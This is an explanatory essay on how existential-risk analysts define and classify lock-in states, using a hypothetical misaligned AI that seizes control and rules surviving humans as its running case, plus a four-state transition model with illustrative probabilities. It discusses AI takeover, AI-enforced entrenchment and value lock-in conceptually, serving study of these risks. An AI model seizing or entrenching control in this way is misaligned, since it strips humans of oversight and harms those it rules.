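# How to define and count lock-in states in scenarios of catastrophic AI risk

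## What a lock-in state is and why the count matters

A lock-in state is a condition of the world that, once entered, is very likely to last for a very long time. Human extinction is the clearest example. Others would be a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow and permanent rule by an artificial intelligence (AI) that humans could not switch off. The idea comes up mostly in the study of existential risk, where philosophers and forecasters list the ways humanity could lose its future, estimate the probability of each, and ask how bad each would be. Their answers depend partly on how they describe each state and where they draw the line between one state and the next.

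### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable development. "Premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) points out that if humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, it would have suffered no catastrophe that could bear on a decision. "Desirable" requires a value judgement, so two analysts can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

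The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord prefers a shorter definition. On a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice*, he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. Potential here is based on the set of all futures that human choices could still bring about, and its size is the value of the best ones realistically within reach. Extinction leaves only one future, which unfolds without human choices. The destruction need not be complete. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that most of the potential be gone and very little remain.

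Extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) puts it. Many people think "existential risk" means only extinction, a mistake that Ord traced to the name itself in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*. Extinction is not necessary because an AI could strip humanity of all power and create a future of almost no value, yet still conserve *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas. Greaves gives the examples of a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never regain advanced technology, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, neither of which involves AI. Extinction is not sufficient because successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling might replace humans, which need not be a loss from an impartial point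 of view.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines catastrophe in terms of lock-in: "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures." He sorts catastrophes by which aspects of the future become fixed. Extinction fixes a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse fixes a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia fixes a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

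EA Forum's *Dystopia* further divides dystopias by how many of the actors living under them want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander's toy example is a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some members want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people approve of a world that has lost most of its value. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion and worlds whose people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

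Another author can divide much the same futures differently. In 2013, Bostrom defined four classes in terms of technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the feasible maximum: extinction before maturity, permanent stagnation short of it, a maturity flawed beyond repair, and ruin after a good start. One of his varieties of stagnation is "recurrent collapse", a never-ending cycle in which civilisation falls and recovers. He counts the whole cycle as one variety, even though life within it would swing between extremes.

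### Misaligned systems, takeover and lock-in

A misaligned system is an AI system whose goals differ from those that its makers, or humanity, would endorse. It need not be hostile to anyone. In an early example of Bostrom's, someone asks a superintelligence (a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans) to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine works as built, but its makers mistakenly made a subordinate goal its supreme one.

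An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. In a conversation published by EA Global, Ord argues for taking this possibility seriously by comparing humans with gorillas. Whether gorillas flourish depends on human choices, because humans are better at solving problems, communicating and cooperating. AI systems that surpassed humans in those respects, and had their own motivation and initiative, would by default end up in the position humans occupy now. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), however, discusses challenges to the leading arguments for existential risk from AI, and notes that such doubts may make work on poverty or climate change relatively more attractive. How likely a takeover is remains a separate question from how to classify the futures that would follow one.

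Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world becomes fixed for a very long time, though writers differ over the exact definition. The locked feature may be who rules, which values guide the rulers, or whether humans exist. Advanced AI could make lock-in easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several mechanisms: surveillance and lie detection, AI supporters whose loyalty does not waver as human loyalty does, commitments that bind indefinitely, and technologies for shaping the preferences of future generations. A global government would also face no competition from other states.

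A lock-in can fall well short of catastrophe. Forethought imagines a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. That loss would be permanent but would leave most of humanity's potential intact.

### The event and the state that follows

A takeover is an event that matters mostly because of the state that follows it. Greaves rejects, for existential catastrophes, a rule that counts only the harm within the event itself, because nearly all of the loss falls in the long future afterwards. Shortly after a totalitarian takeover, even one that seemed certain to last, an observer could not be sure that it was permanent. The probability of a takeover is therefore not the same as the probability of permanent rule.

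Events and end states do not correspond one to one. Bostrom's 2002 list puts one kind of event, the creation of a badly programmed superintelligence, under two different end states: "bangs", his word for sudden extinction, and "shrieks", futures in which some advanced successor to present-day humanity exists but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Different events could also produce the same end state. An intolerant political movement might build a stable tyranny, for example, but the same tyranny might result if a few people chose the goals of the first superintelligence. In *An aspirationally comprehensive typology of future locked-in scenarios*, Weibel (2023) avoids this problem by classifying only the end states.

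One case makes the difficulties concrete. A misaligned system takes control from the world's governments, and humans have no means of taking it back. Humans survive. The system confines them to a few regions, say, and leaves them little to live on. Later its treatment of them may change: it may give them land and freedom, or press them harder, or in the end kill them. Until then, at least, the same system rules the same species. (Any numbers that go with this case are inventions, for illustration only.)

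It is reasonable, though not safe, to assume that humans would survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that a takeover by misaligned systems would kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely, and he warns that the subject is very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because he thinks humans would fight back. Both views allow for an outcome in which many people survive under a ruler they did not choose.

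The case is hard to classify among Ord's types of dystopia. If only humans count as living under the arrangement, and none of them want it, the dystopia is undesired. If the ruling system also counts as an actor, the same world is an enforced dystopia. If the system then changes human preferences until most people approve, the world becomes a desired dystopia, even though the same system still rules.

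### A list whose rows overlap

A list of risks with three rows for extinction, AI takeover and permanent totalitarianism mixes states with an event. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples of existential risk. Both are states, while a takeover is an event that can lead to either. A scenario in which an AI system seizes control and kills everyone belongs under both "extinction" and "AI takeover". One in which the system seizes control and monitors every surviving human forever belongs under both "AI takeover" and "permanent totalitarianism". The running case could fall under all three rows if harsh rule lasted for ages and then ended in killing.

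Overlap between scenarios matters as soon as an analyst adds up their probabilities. Bostrom described estimating humanity's chances directly by giving each specific failure a probability and subtracting the sum from one. That works only if no future is counted twice. Compilers of scenarios are aware of this problem. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list where readers are invited to put a probability on every item, accepts new scenarios only if they do not substantially overlap with existing ones. Herrington thinks he may eventually have to revisit the boundaries between the scenarios in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*.

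Even without the overlap, the row for AI takeover would cover very different outcomes. In Weibel's typology, the sentient beings who do not hold most of the power might have minds optimised for suffering, for bliss, or for neither. Separately, they might or might not have a guaranteed standard of living, some control over their surroundings, or a right not to have others end their existence. Forethought similarly argues that society under a dictator's permanently stable global regime could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. A society ruled by a misaligned system seems unlikely to reach the top of that range, but its human subjects could live in misery or in comfort. An analyst who gives the whole row one value is averaging over those lives with weights that readers of the list can't see.

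There is a reasonable argument that these distinctions don't matter much. Greenblatt, in notes that Redwood Research published, argues that on typical worldviews people should probably act much the same whether a takeover would carry a 10% or a 90% chance of extinction. Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, similarly says that the concept of existential risk is most useful where likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If every future under a misaligned ruler is worth almost nothing compared with what humanity could have achieved, there is no point in dividing those futures more finely.

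But an analyst who gives serious weight to how the surviving humans fare will not accept that assumption, and neither will one who thinks that suffering on a vast scale would be far worse than an empty universe. Some policies might also leave the chance of a takeover unchanged while improving how the system would treat people afterwards. A list with a single row for takeover would show no benefit from those policies.

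Before filling in any probabilities, then, the analyst has three questions to answer:

- What makes a state locked in? Ten years of rule by the system is surely too short, and a demand for literal eternity would exclude everything, so the analyst needs some length of time and some tolerance for the chance of escape.
- When are two locked-in futures the same state? Gentle rule and harsh rule by one system could be a single state with changing conditions, or two states with a route between them.
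- How should the analyst value a state whose conditions change? A century of confinement might come before a million years of comfort, or the comfort might come first and last only a century.

An analyst first defines lock-in, then describes the state, then judges when it begins and how long it would last. These steps let the analyst decide whether rule by a misaligned system is one lock-in or several, and assign values to the conditions that change within it. Finally, the analyst combines the separate lock-ins into one estimate of risk.

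## Choosing a definition of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future agree that human extinction would be a lock-in, but they agree less about whether the term covers a ruler who could change course but never will, or a society that keeps its values because it has thought hard about them. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key things about society, such as who holds power or which religions and ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls it "dynamism" when such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. These definitions are clear enough for most conversations, but they leave a wide gap between millennia and billions of years, and they don't specify whether a locked-in feature is one that nobody can change or one that nobody will.

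Other writers have offered at least five definitions of lock-in that are more precise. These are based on inability to change, probable persistence, reduced uncertainty, rule by one agency with stable values, and path-dependence.

### Inability to change

Ord introduces the term in *The Precipice* while discussing dystopias from which there is no recovery. He writes, in a sentence William MacAskill (2025) quotes in *Better Futures*, that key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The test is whether anyone could change them, regardless of whether anyone is likely to.

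Researchers outside the study of existential risk use the word in a similar way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes lock-in as the process by which an established choice becomes difficult to reverse. In technology, this is often due less to a product's merits than to sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a stricter definition, the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. "Difficult", "almost impossible" and "irreversible" are quite different standards, and only "irreversible" means that a locked-in state can never be left.

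Whatever the standard, the analyst has to say whose abilities count. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), decline to use Ord's test because it is often hard to specify which entities have which options, especially when someone has created those entities to dislike certain changes. Suppose a government builds an AI system to guard its constitution. The system commands the army and could repeal any article in an afternoon, but its makers gave it a lasting aversion to doing so. The constitution is almost impossible to change if only the citizens' abilities count, but not if the system's physical abilities count too.

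Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters that in this context he saw no sense in a strong distinction between not wanting to change something and being unable to. A big part of his account of how lock-in could happen is that people could design AI systems with stable preferences, so a definition that depends on the distinction would be hardest to apply to the cases he most wants to describe. MacAskill similarly objects that in some of the central cases of lock-in, powerful agents could change their minds but instead go on shaping society in the same way indefinitely.

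This objection is strong, but it is weaker against Ord's test in its original setting. Ord's idea of potential depends on human choices, so in a world ruled by a misaligned system, only the humans' abilities count, not the system's ability to step down. The test becomes ambiguous again when the ruler is human. An immortal dictator's choices are human choices, so if he could restore everyone's freedom tomorrow, then in some sense humanity could still restore it.

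### Probable persistence

In the same interview with Future Matters, Finnveden defines lock-in as predictable stability. A property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, whatever the reason. For example, the people who might have changed it may be unable, unwilling or dead.

An analyst can test for lock-in by choosing a feature x, an interval from t₁ to t₂, with t₂ much later than t₁, and error bounds within which x still counts as fundamentally the same. The feature is locked in over the interval if every measurement of x falls within the bounds. A regime can pass this test even if it has amended some of its laws. Values are hard to measure directly, so the analyst needs an observable proxy for them, such as which rules the regime enforces.

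The two versions can give different results. A regime that survived for ages by luck would pass the interval test, even though an informed observer at the start would have expected it to fall. Finnveden's forward-looking version would exclude this regime. His version is the useful one for a list of possible futures, since nobody can yet take the measurements that the interval test requires.

MacAskill considers defining a locked-in state as any state of society that persists with high probability. He compares it to an absorbing state in a Markov process, a model in which a system moves between states with given probabilities. Once the system enters an absorbing state, it never leaves. He worries about what counts as persisting. A standard that is too permissive would include futures that do not seem locked in, such as "common-sense utopia", a world of happy people who are free to do almost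 anything that harms nobody. If this utopia lasted for thousands of years, it would count as one persisting state under a coarse enough description, however much life within it changed. One that is too strict would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because no single condition lasts.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a broader definition, under which civilisation is locked in once it reaches a state that it will almost certainly never leave, or once it enters that state's basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place, as a ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley rolls to the bottom. This definition therefore includes a world that is still changing but already heading for its final state. It does not specify how much detail to use in describing that state, a problem that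 also arises for the "persistent states" of Greaves and MacAskill.

### Pseudo-objective probability

The probability in "very probably" cannot be just somebody's belief, because a dictator could then lock in his rule by convincing everyone that it would last. Fully objective probability has problems too. If the laws of physics fix every event in advance, every future has a probability of zero or one. The long run was then settled from the beginning, and no later event could lock anything in.

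Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take a middle way that they call pseudo-objective probability. They imagine an observer who is much better informed than anyone alive and has watched the course of millions of civilisations similar to ours. Even this observer would treat some things as random, such as the weather and the precise genes of people not yet born. A feature is very stable if this observer would give it a very high probability of lasting for a very long time.

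With this definition, an analyst can say "this institution is 50% likely to be very stable". The statement involves two people's probabilities. Let p be the observer's probability that the institution will last a million years, and call the institution very stable if p is at least 95%. The analyst does not know p, and the 50% is the analyst's probability that p is at least 95%.

An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to keep the two apart. Institution A depends on a safeguard that either works or doesn't. The observer would know which, but the analyst can't tell and thinks that p is equally likely to be 98% or 2%. Institution B depends on events that even the observer can't predict, and the analyst is sure that its p is 50%. The analyst's overall probability that A will last a million years is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5, the same as for B. But the analyst thinks A is 50% likely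 to be very stable and is sure that B isn't. Research into the safeguard could show whether A is very stable, but no research could predict whether B will last.

The definition also allows people to be wrong about lock-in, which Finnveden gave as a reason for adopting it. For example, a population might expect its rulers to be gone within a generation when the observer would expect them to rule for a million years.

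Nobody can consult the observer. Two analysts who disagree about p may also disagree about which civilisations are similar to ours, or about which processes are truly unpredictable and which nobody has yet learned to predict. Pseudo-objective probability clarifies what they disagree about but doesn't provide a way to settle it.

### Reduced uncertainty

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and that uncertainty is significantly lower afterwards. In particular, far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

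Under this definition, a lock-in happens at a moment, whereas predictable stability is a property of an ongoing condition. The "before" half of the definition also excludes trivial cases. The strength of gravity will very probably stay the same for billions of years, but no event in human history locked it in, because it was never in doubt. Likewise, if an informed observer could have predicted a century earlier that AI systems would end up in control, the day they seized power would not be the moment of lock-in.

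The locked-in feature can be the absence of something. *AGI and Lock-in* gives an example in which many independent groups send waves of space colonists in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. No regime or set of values has won, but a large class of futures, those in which a single authority governs everyone, has been ruled out.

Finnveden and his co-authors are especially concerned with what they call global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The subset may contain more than one set of values, so two empires with opposed creeds could be in global value lock-in if neither was likely to convert to a third creed and no other power was likely to arise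 with one.

Global value lock-in can count as such even if it ends before the civilisation does, as long as it lasts for millions of years or more and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. For instance, a civilisation that began on Earth might keep the same values for a billion years until it met aliens.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their test does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about how society should look from the settled views of a thoughtful society. Uncertainty has fallen in both cases. The thoughtful society remains open to changing its mind, but is unlikely to because it has already reflected so much. Most people would want to avoid the rash decision and might welcome the thoughtful society, so a list of lock-ins that did not distinguish them would be a poor guide to what to prevent.

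The model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* illustrates the same problem. Human and AI agents estimate a quantity and partly trust one another's estimates. With N agents and degrees of mutual trust λ₁ and λ₂, the critical threshold is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. When the product was 0.9, the group's belief converged on the truth. When it was 1.1, the belief converged on a false value in all 15 simulations. An observer who did not know the true value would have become more certain of the group's final belief in both cases, although the agents' trust in one another outweighed the evidence only above the threshold.

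### One ruler with stable values

*Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) defines lock-in more narrowly, using Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI is the singleton and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. If its rule extends to all life that began on Earth, the lock-in is global. Riedel argues that a stable, goal-directed AGI could feasibly fix its goals permanently, and reviews the evidence for and against this.

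This definition is easier to apply than the others because the analyst has to find out whether one agency is at the top and whether its values are changing, which is a more concrete task than assessing the whole range of long-run possibilities. But it describes only one route to lock-in. It excludes the two empires with opposed creeds, and it excludes extinction because nobody is left to hold values. The colonists who scatter through space make a singleton impossible, so their dispersal could never produce a global lock-in under this definition, though it is itself a lock-in under the before-and-after test, which Riedel later helped to write.

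Stable values also don't guarantee stable policies. A system that cared only about mathematical research might feed humans well while it needed their labour, then neglect them once it had better machines, without any change in its values.

### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill's own proposal appears in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the *Better Futures* collection. He is answering the objection that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything people do now will wash out over long enough periods. To answer it he needs effects that meet three conditions:

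1. They could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
2. They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
3. They predictably change the expected value of future civilisation, even in the very distant future.

He calls such effects persistent path-dependence. His example is a contest between the United States and China to become the global hegemon after someone creates a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Whoever wins, the system of government might change dramatically over time. Even if no part of the winner's first constitution survived, the victory could still matter in the long run, because futures after an American victory might differ in average value from futures after a Chinese one.

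The duration in the second condition is relative to the civilisation's lifespan. Values that held for two million years would last long enough for global value lock-in, but in a civilisation that lasted a trillion years, they would occupy only two millionths of that time, which is hardly a meaningful fraction.

The third condition complicates even extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually develop higher intelligence and rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Those rough figures imply about a one-in-four chance that nobody would replace humanity. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if there were no replacements. Extinction would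 still change the expected value of the future, but the size of the change would depend on a judgement about who would replace humanity.

MacAskill calls the before-and-after test the best definition of lock-in he knows of. He also thinks that, on this test, lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. The boundary is unclear because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no exact meaning. For example, if a hundred sets of values were equally likely to prevail, an event that left only one in play would surely be a lock-in, and an event that left eighty surely wouldn't. An event that left ten could be classed either way, depending on the cutoff chosen.

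He therefore prefers to treat lock-in as a matter of degree. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, he adds that the term "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting the essay, and that it may lead people to underestimate what they can achieve by improving civilisation's course. He uses it only as a simplification for large amounts of path-dependence.

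The before-and-after test has no sharp cutoff, but "almost impossible", "very probable" and "a meaningful fraction" are just as vague. An analyst can choose a threshold for each and publish it, so that readers who prefer a different one can redo the classification.

### Six test cases

The table applies the five definitions to six cases. A plain "yes" under reduced uncertainty or persistent path-dependence holds only if the outcome was open beforehand.

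| Case | Inability to change | Probable persistence | Reduced uncertainty | One ruler, stable values | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody rules | Yes, unless equally good successors were certain |
| A ruler who could change course but never will | Yes for the subjects, no for the ruler | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ruler is an AGI at the top of the world order | Yes, if other likely rulers would have done better or worse |
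| Endless boom and bust | The cycle, if nobody can end it | The cycle but not its phases | The cycle but not its phases | No, unless such a ruler's values maintain it | Yes, if the cycle changes the value of the future |
| US or Chinese hegemony, then large changes of regime | No | No | Yes, if the victory narrows what can eventually happen | No, unless an AGI rules throughout with the same values | Yes, if the victory changes the value of the future |
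| A reflective society that stays open to argument | No | Yes, if it is very unlikely to change its mind | Yes, on the same condition | No, unless it is itself an AGI singleton | Yes, unless reflection would lead to the same views from any start |
| A misaligned system rules, and its treatment of humans may change | For humans, both the rule and the treatment; for the system, neither | The rule but not the treatment | The rule but not the treatment | The system's values | The rule, if it changes the value of the future |

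In the hegemony case, definitions that require something to stay the same give a different answer from definitions that require only a lasting difference. If governments and values both change after the victory, an analyst who looks for a persistent feature will not count the victory as lock-in. That may be a mistake if the victory ruled out half of the good futures, but it may also be right, because "the United States won" does not describe how anyone lives a million years later.

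The verdicts on the reflective society depend partly on how moral inquiry works. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think all institutions willing to do ambitious philosophy might eventually behave in very similar ways, even from a very wide range of starting points. If so, the society's views would be stable but not path-dependent. A well-informed observer would have known roughly where reflection would lead, so there would have been little uncertainty to reduce. If different starting points lead to different conclusions, the society has locked in one of several possible results, even if it is open-minded.

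Ord's test gives its strangest result in the running case. The humans have no power over the system, so from their side the harsh treatment is almost impossible to change. Yet it might end next year if the system's plans changed. People may thus be unable to change a condition that isn't likely to last. Defining lock-in by probable persistence gives the more natural result that the system's rule is locked in, if it is likely enough to endure, but the harsh treatment is not.

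### Matching the definition to the purpose

Ord's test suits an analyst who wants to know whether humans could recover from a disaster by their own efforts. It applies directly to proposals to preserve ways out, such as an off switch, but only if the analyst specifies who is supposed to use them.

Riedel's definition works well in arguments about what AI makes feasible. One clear example of a ruler that could keep its values forever is enough to prove that value lock-in is possible, so these arguments do not need a complete list of the forms lock-in could take.

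The before-and-after test is more useful for a historian, or for a forecaster trying to identify the decisive moment, because it focuses on which outcomes were still possible and when they stopped being possible. Persistent path-dependence is the best guide to where to focus effort now, because a feature that would have come about whatever people did gives nobody a reason to act, even if it lasts for a billion years.

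An analyst who lists end states and assigns them probabilities needs the definition of lock-in as probable persistence, because each entry is a condition of the world and the analyst is estimating how likely it is and how long it would last. Each entry should name the locked feature, the horizon and the probability threshold. In the running case, an entry might read "the misaligned system rules; one million years; at least 95% by the informed observer's reckoning". These figures are invented, but stating them lets a reader who prefers a horizon of ten thousand years see what to change.

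Adding a note to each entry on what could still change the locked-in state would fix most of the drawback that Finnveden and his co-authors admit. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can be stable against some things and not others. For example, certain people might be the only ones who can change its values. The reflective society's values would be listed as stable against everything except a better argument, and the system's rule in the running case as stable against everything except the system's own decision to give it up. Readers could then tell which world they would rather live in, even if the two entries had the same horizon and threshold.

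## Describing the state: which features and in how much detail

A state described as "the misaligned system rules" might include a world in which the system has killed every human, or one in which human governors run the cities and the system intervenes once a decade. Analysts who disagree about whether those worlds count will assign different probabilities to the same description. A usable description lets someone who didn't write it decide whether any imagined world is in the state.

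### Persistent states as sets of microstates

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, formally define what such a description picks out. They argue that effects on the far future matter most in many present choices, so they too have to answer the objection that such effects wash out. They start with a space S of "all possible fine-grained states the world could be in" at one instant. Each point in S is a microstate, a complete description of the world at that instant, and history is a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, if the world is in A, "the expected time for which it remains in A is extremely long".

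On this account, human extinction is the enormous set of all arrangements of matter that include no living human. After extinction, the world would keep changing as forests grew over the cities and the continents drifted, but it would almost certainly never leave that set.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares a persistent state to the hole on a putting green. Wind blows a golf ball back and forth across the green until it drops into the hole, where it stays. The comparison is a little misleading, because a ball in a hole hardly moves, while a world in a persistent state may change a great deal. A deep bunker with steep sides would be closer, since the ball can roll about in it but can't get out.

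The 2019 and 2021 versions of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* can classify the same regime differently. The 2019 version uses the term "attractor state" and requires that the world "tends to remain in A for an extremely long time", while the 2021 version requires that the expected time in the state be extremely long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 99% chance of falling within ten years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. Its expected duration is about ten million years, so it passes the 2021 test, but it fails the 2019 test because it will almost certainly be gone within a decade. An analyst who has defined lock-in as probable persistence should keep the idea of a subset of S but replace the expected time with the probability of lasting through the horizon.

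Read strictly, the 2021 definition also has to hold for every point in A. The set "humans exist" includes microstates in which the last few survivors are starving, and from those the expected time to extinction is short. The 2019 wording is less strict because it concerns what happens once the world enters A. An analyst can leave such microstates out of the set, or judge persistence only from the conditions in which the world is likely to enter it.

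Greaves and MacAskill describe several persistent states besides extinction. In one, a superintelligence takes over and eliminates humans or permanently suppresses them. In another, which they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses its lead to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, an AI army rules out a coup, and before he dies the leader hands control to an AI successor that shares his goals. He might write those goals in directly, have the system learn them from his speech and behaviour, or have it run a digital copy of his brain. They argue that either kind of rule could last as long as civilisation does, and that different versions of it are persistent states of very different value. The population could be large, because a ruler with almost any large project would want a large workforce, possibly mostly AIs whose welfare might count.

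The 2019 version gives two more examples. The first is a world government, which might grow out of the United Nations, follow a third world war, or arise because one country came to dominate the rest. If it persisted, a constitution written around the interests of a few founding powers would continue to give too little weight to everyone else's. The second is climate change, which might permanently slow economic growth, though Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that they are unsure whether it qualifies. The harm would last if it were mainly a climate less suited to human life, but it would end once people had adapted if it were mainly a costly period of adaptation. Whether warming counts as a persistent state therefore depends on which of these harms we use to describe it.

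### Persistence depends on the description

Greaves and MacAskill count both the existence and the non-existence of humanity as persistent states, so the world is always in one or the other. This fits poorly with their method for having a lasting influence, which starts from a world that is not yet in any of the states in question. The method still works, because it only requires that someone can change the odds of moving between the two states, but the example shows how easily a description can qualify as a persistent state.

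In the online forum discussion *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, Tristan D (2024) asked, if extinction and non-extinction are both attractor states, "what exactly isn't an attractor state?" Another participant, JackM, replied that any state that isn't very persistent doesn't qualify. His example was a ceasefire between Israel and Gaza, which history suggests would not last long.

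The reply is correct but incomplete. Some descriptions clearly fail the test, but the same world fits many descriptions. A world with a ceasefire is also one in which humans exist and one in which matter exists, so we can't say whether it is "in a persistent state" until we specify which description we are testing.

If one set of microstates contains another, a world that starts in the smaller set stays in the larger one at least as long. The world never leaves S itself, or the set described by "matter exists", so knowing that it is in either set doesn't help a reader predict the future. A single microstate is so detailed that the world leaves it as soon as one particle moves. An analyst can always get more persistence by making the description vaguer, so persistence alone isn't enough to determine how much detail to include.

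JackM had also proposed that a United States victory in a race to superintelligence would be an attractor state. Two days after his first question, Tristan D asked which microstates make up A in this case, since much of the world would go on changing after such a victory. He asked whether the feature that persisted would be American dominance, liberty, democracy or wellbeing. JackM answered that he meant dominance by the United States as opposed to China, and that he expected this to lead to more freedom.

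That answer is better because it names a locked feature. But the feature that is supposed to last is dominance, while the reason for caring is freedom, and one could continue without the other. If the analyst's judgement of value rests on freedom, either the description should include freedom and still pass the persistence test, or the analyst should state separately how likely freedom is under lasting dominance.

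A reasonable rule is to use the narrowest description that still passes the test, counting only features that affect the value of the future. In the running case, "the system rules" may well pass, but "the system rules and treats humans badly" probably doesn't. "The system rules and never paints the Moon green" might pass, but the added detail can be left out because it doesn't affect the future's value. The rule stops an analyst from making a state pass by describing it vaguely, but it doesn't always give a unique answer, since two narrow descriptions can both pass without either containing the other.

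### Four states for the running case

The features that matter most in the running case are who rules, whether humans are alive, and how they live. Four states cover the main combinations:

- O: open human government, in which humans still run their own affairs and can change how they do it.
- T: AI rule that treats humans well.
- H: AI rule that treats humans badly.
- X: AI rule after human extinction.

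Each letter stands for a vast set of microstates. The arrows in the diagram show which moves are possible.

```
        O ----------+
      /   \         |
     v     v        |
     T <-> H        |
      \   /         |
       v v          |
        X <---------+
```

A takeover moves the world from O to one of the other three states. The system can then switch between good and bad treatment, and from either it can kill the remaining humans or let them die out. No arrow leads out of X, and none leads back to O, because we assume that humans cannot regain control and, in this simple version, that the system never gives it up.

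A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to another in a given period. The next table gives invented probabilities for one century. Each row represents a state at the start of the century, and each column represents a state at the end. The probabilities in each row add up to 1.

| From | to O | to T | to H | to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
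| H | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A group of states is a closed set if the world can move between the states in it but never leave the group. Here T, H and X together are closed, since every route from one of them leads to another of the three. X is also closed by itself, and a closed set of one state is called an absorbing state. T and H without X are not closed, because both have a route to extinction. So with these numbers, "the system rules" is a feature the world can never lose, but "the system rules over living humans" can end, and "the system treats humans badly" has a 20% chance of ending within the century.

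Closed sets also address MacAskill's worry about an endless cycle of boom and bust, because the two phases together form a closed set within which the world keeps alternating.

The zeros in the table are strong claims. If the system had a one in ten thousand chance per century of handing power back, the first column would contain a small number instead of a zero, and T, H and X would no longer be closed in the strict sense. They might still be a lock-in state, since that requires only that escape be very unlikely within the horizon. Whether escape is that unlikely depends on how the small chance adds up over many centuries, which is a question about duration. When describing the state, the analyst should record which zeros are simplifying assumptions and which rest on an argument that the move is impossible.

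The diagram leaves out many possible futures. If an asteroid killed everyone before any takeover, the world would have no humans and no AI ruler, which is not X, and a permanent human dictatorship is not O. A full partition of the future would need additional boxes for both.

#### When two conditions can share a box

Merging T and H into one box, "the system rules and humans are alive", would simplify the diagram, but whether it makes predictions worse depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The chance of returning to open human government is zero from both, so merging them doesn't affect that prediction. The chance of extinction in the next century is 1% from T and 10% from H, so the chance from the merged box depends on how likely good and bad treatment are at the start of the century. If they were equally likely, it would be 5.5%.

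In general, several conditions can share a box without making predictions less accurate if they all have the same chance of moving to any given other box. This test shows whether a description is detailed enough for making predictions, but the number of lock-ins to count also depends on why the analyst is counting them.

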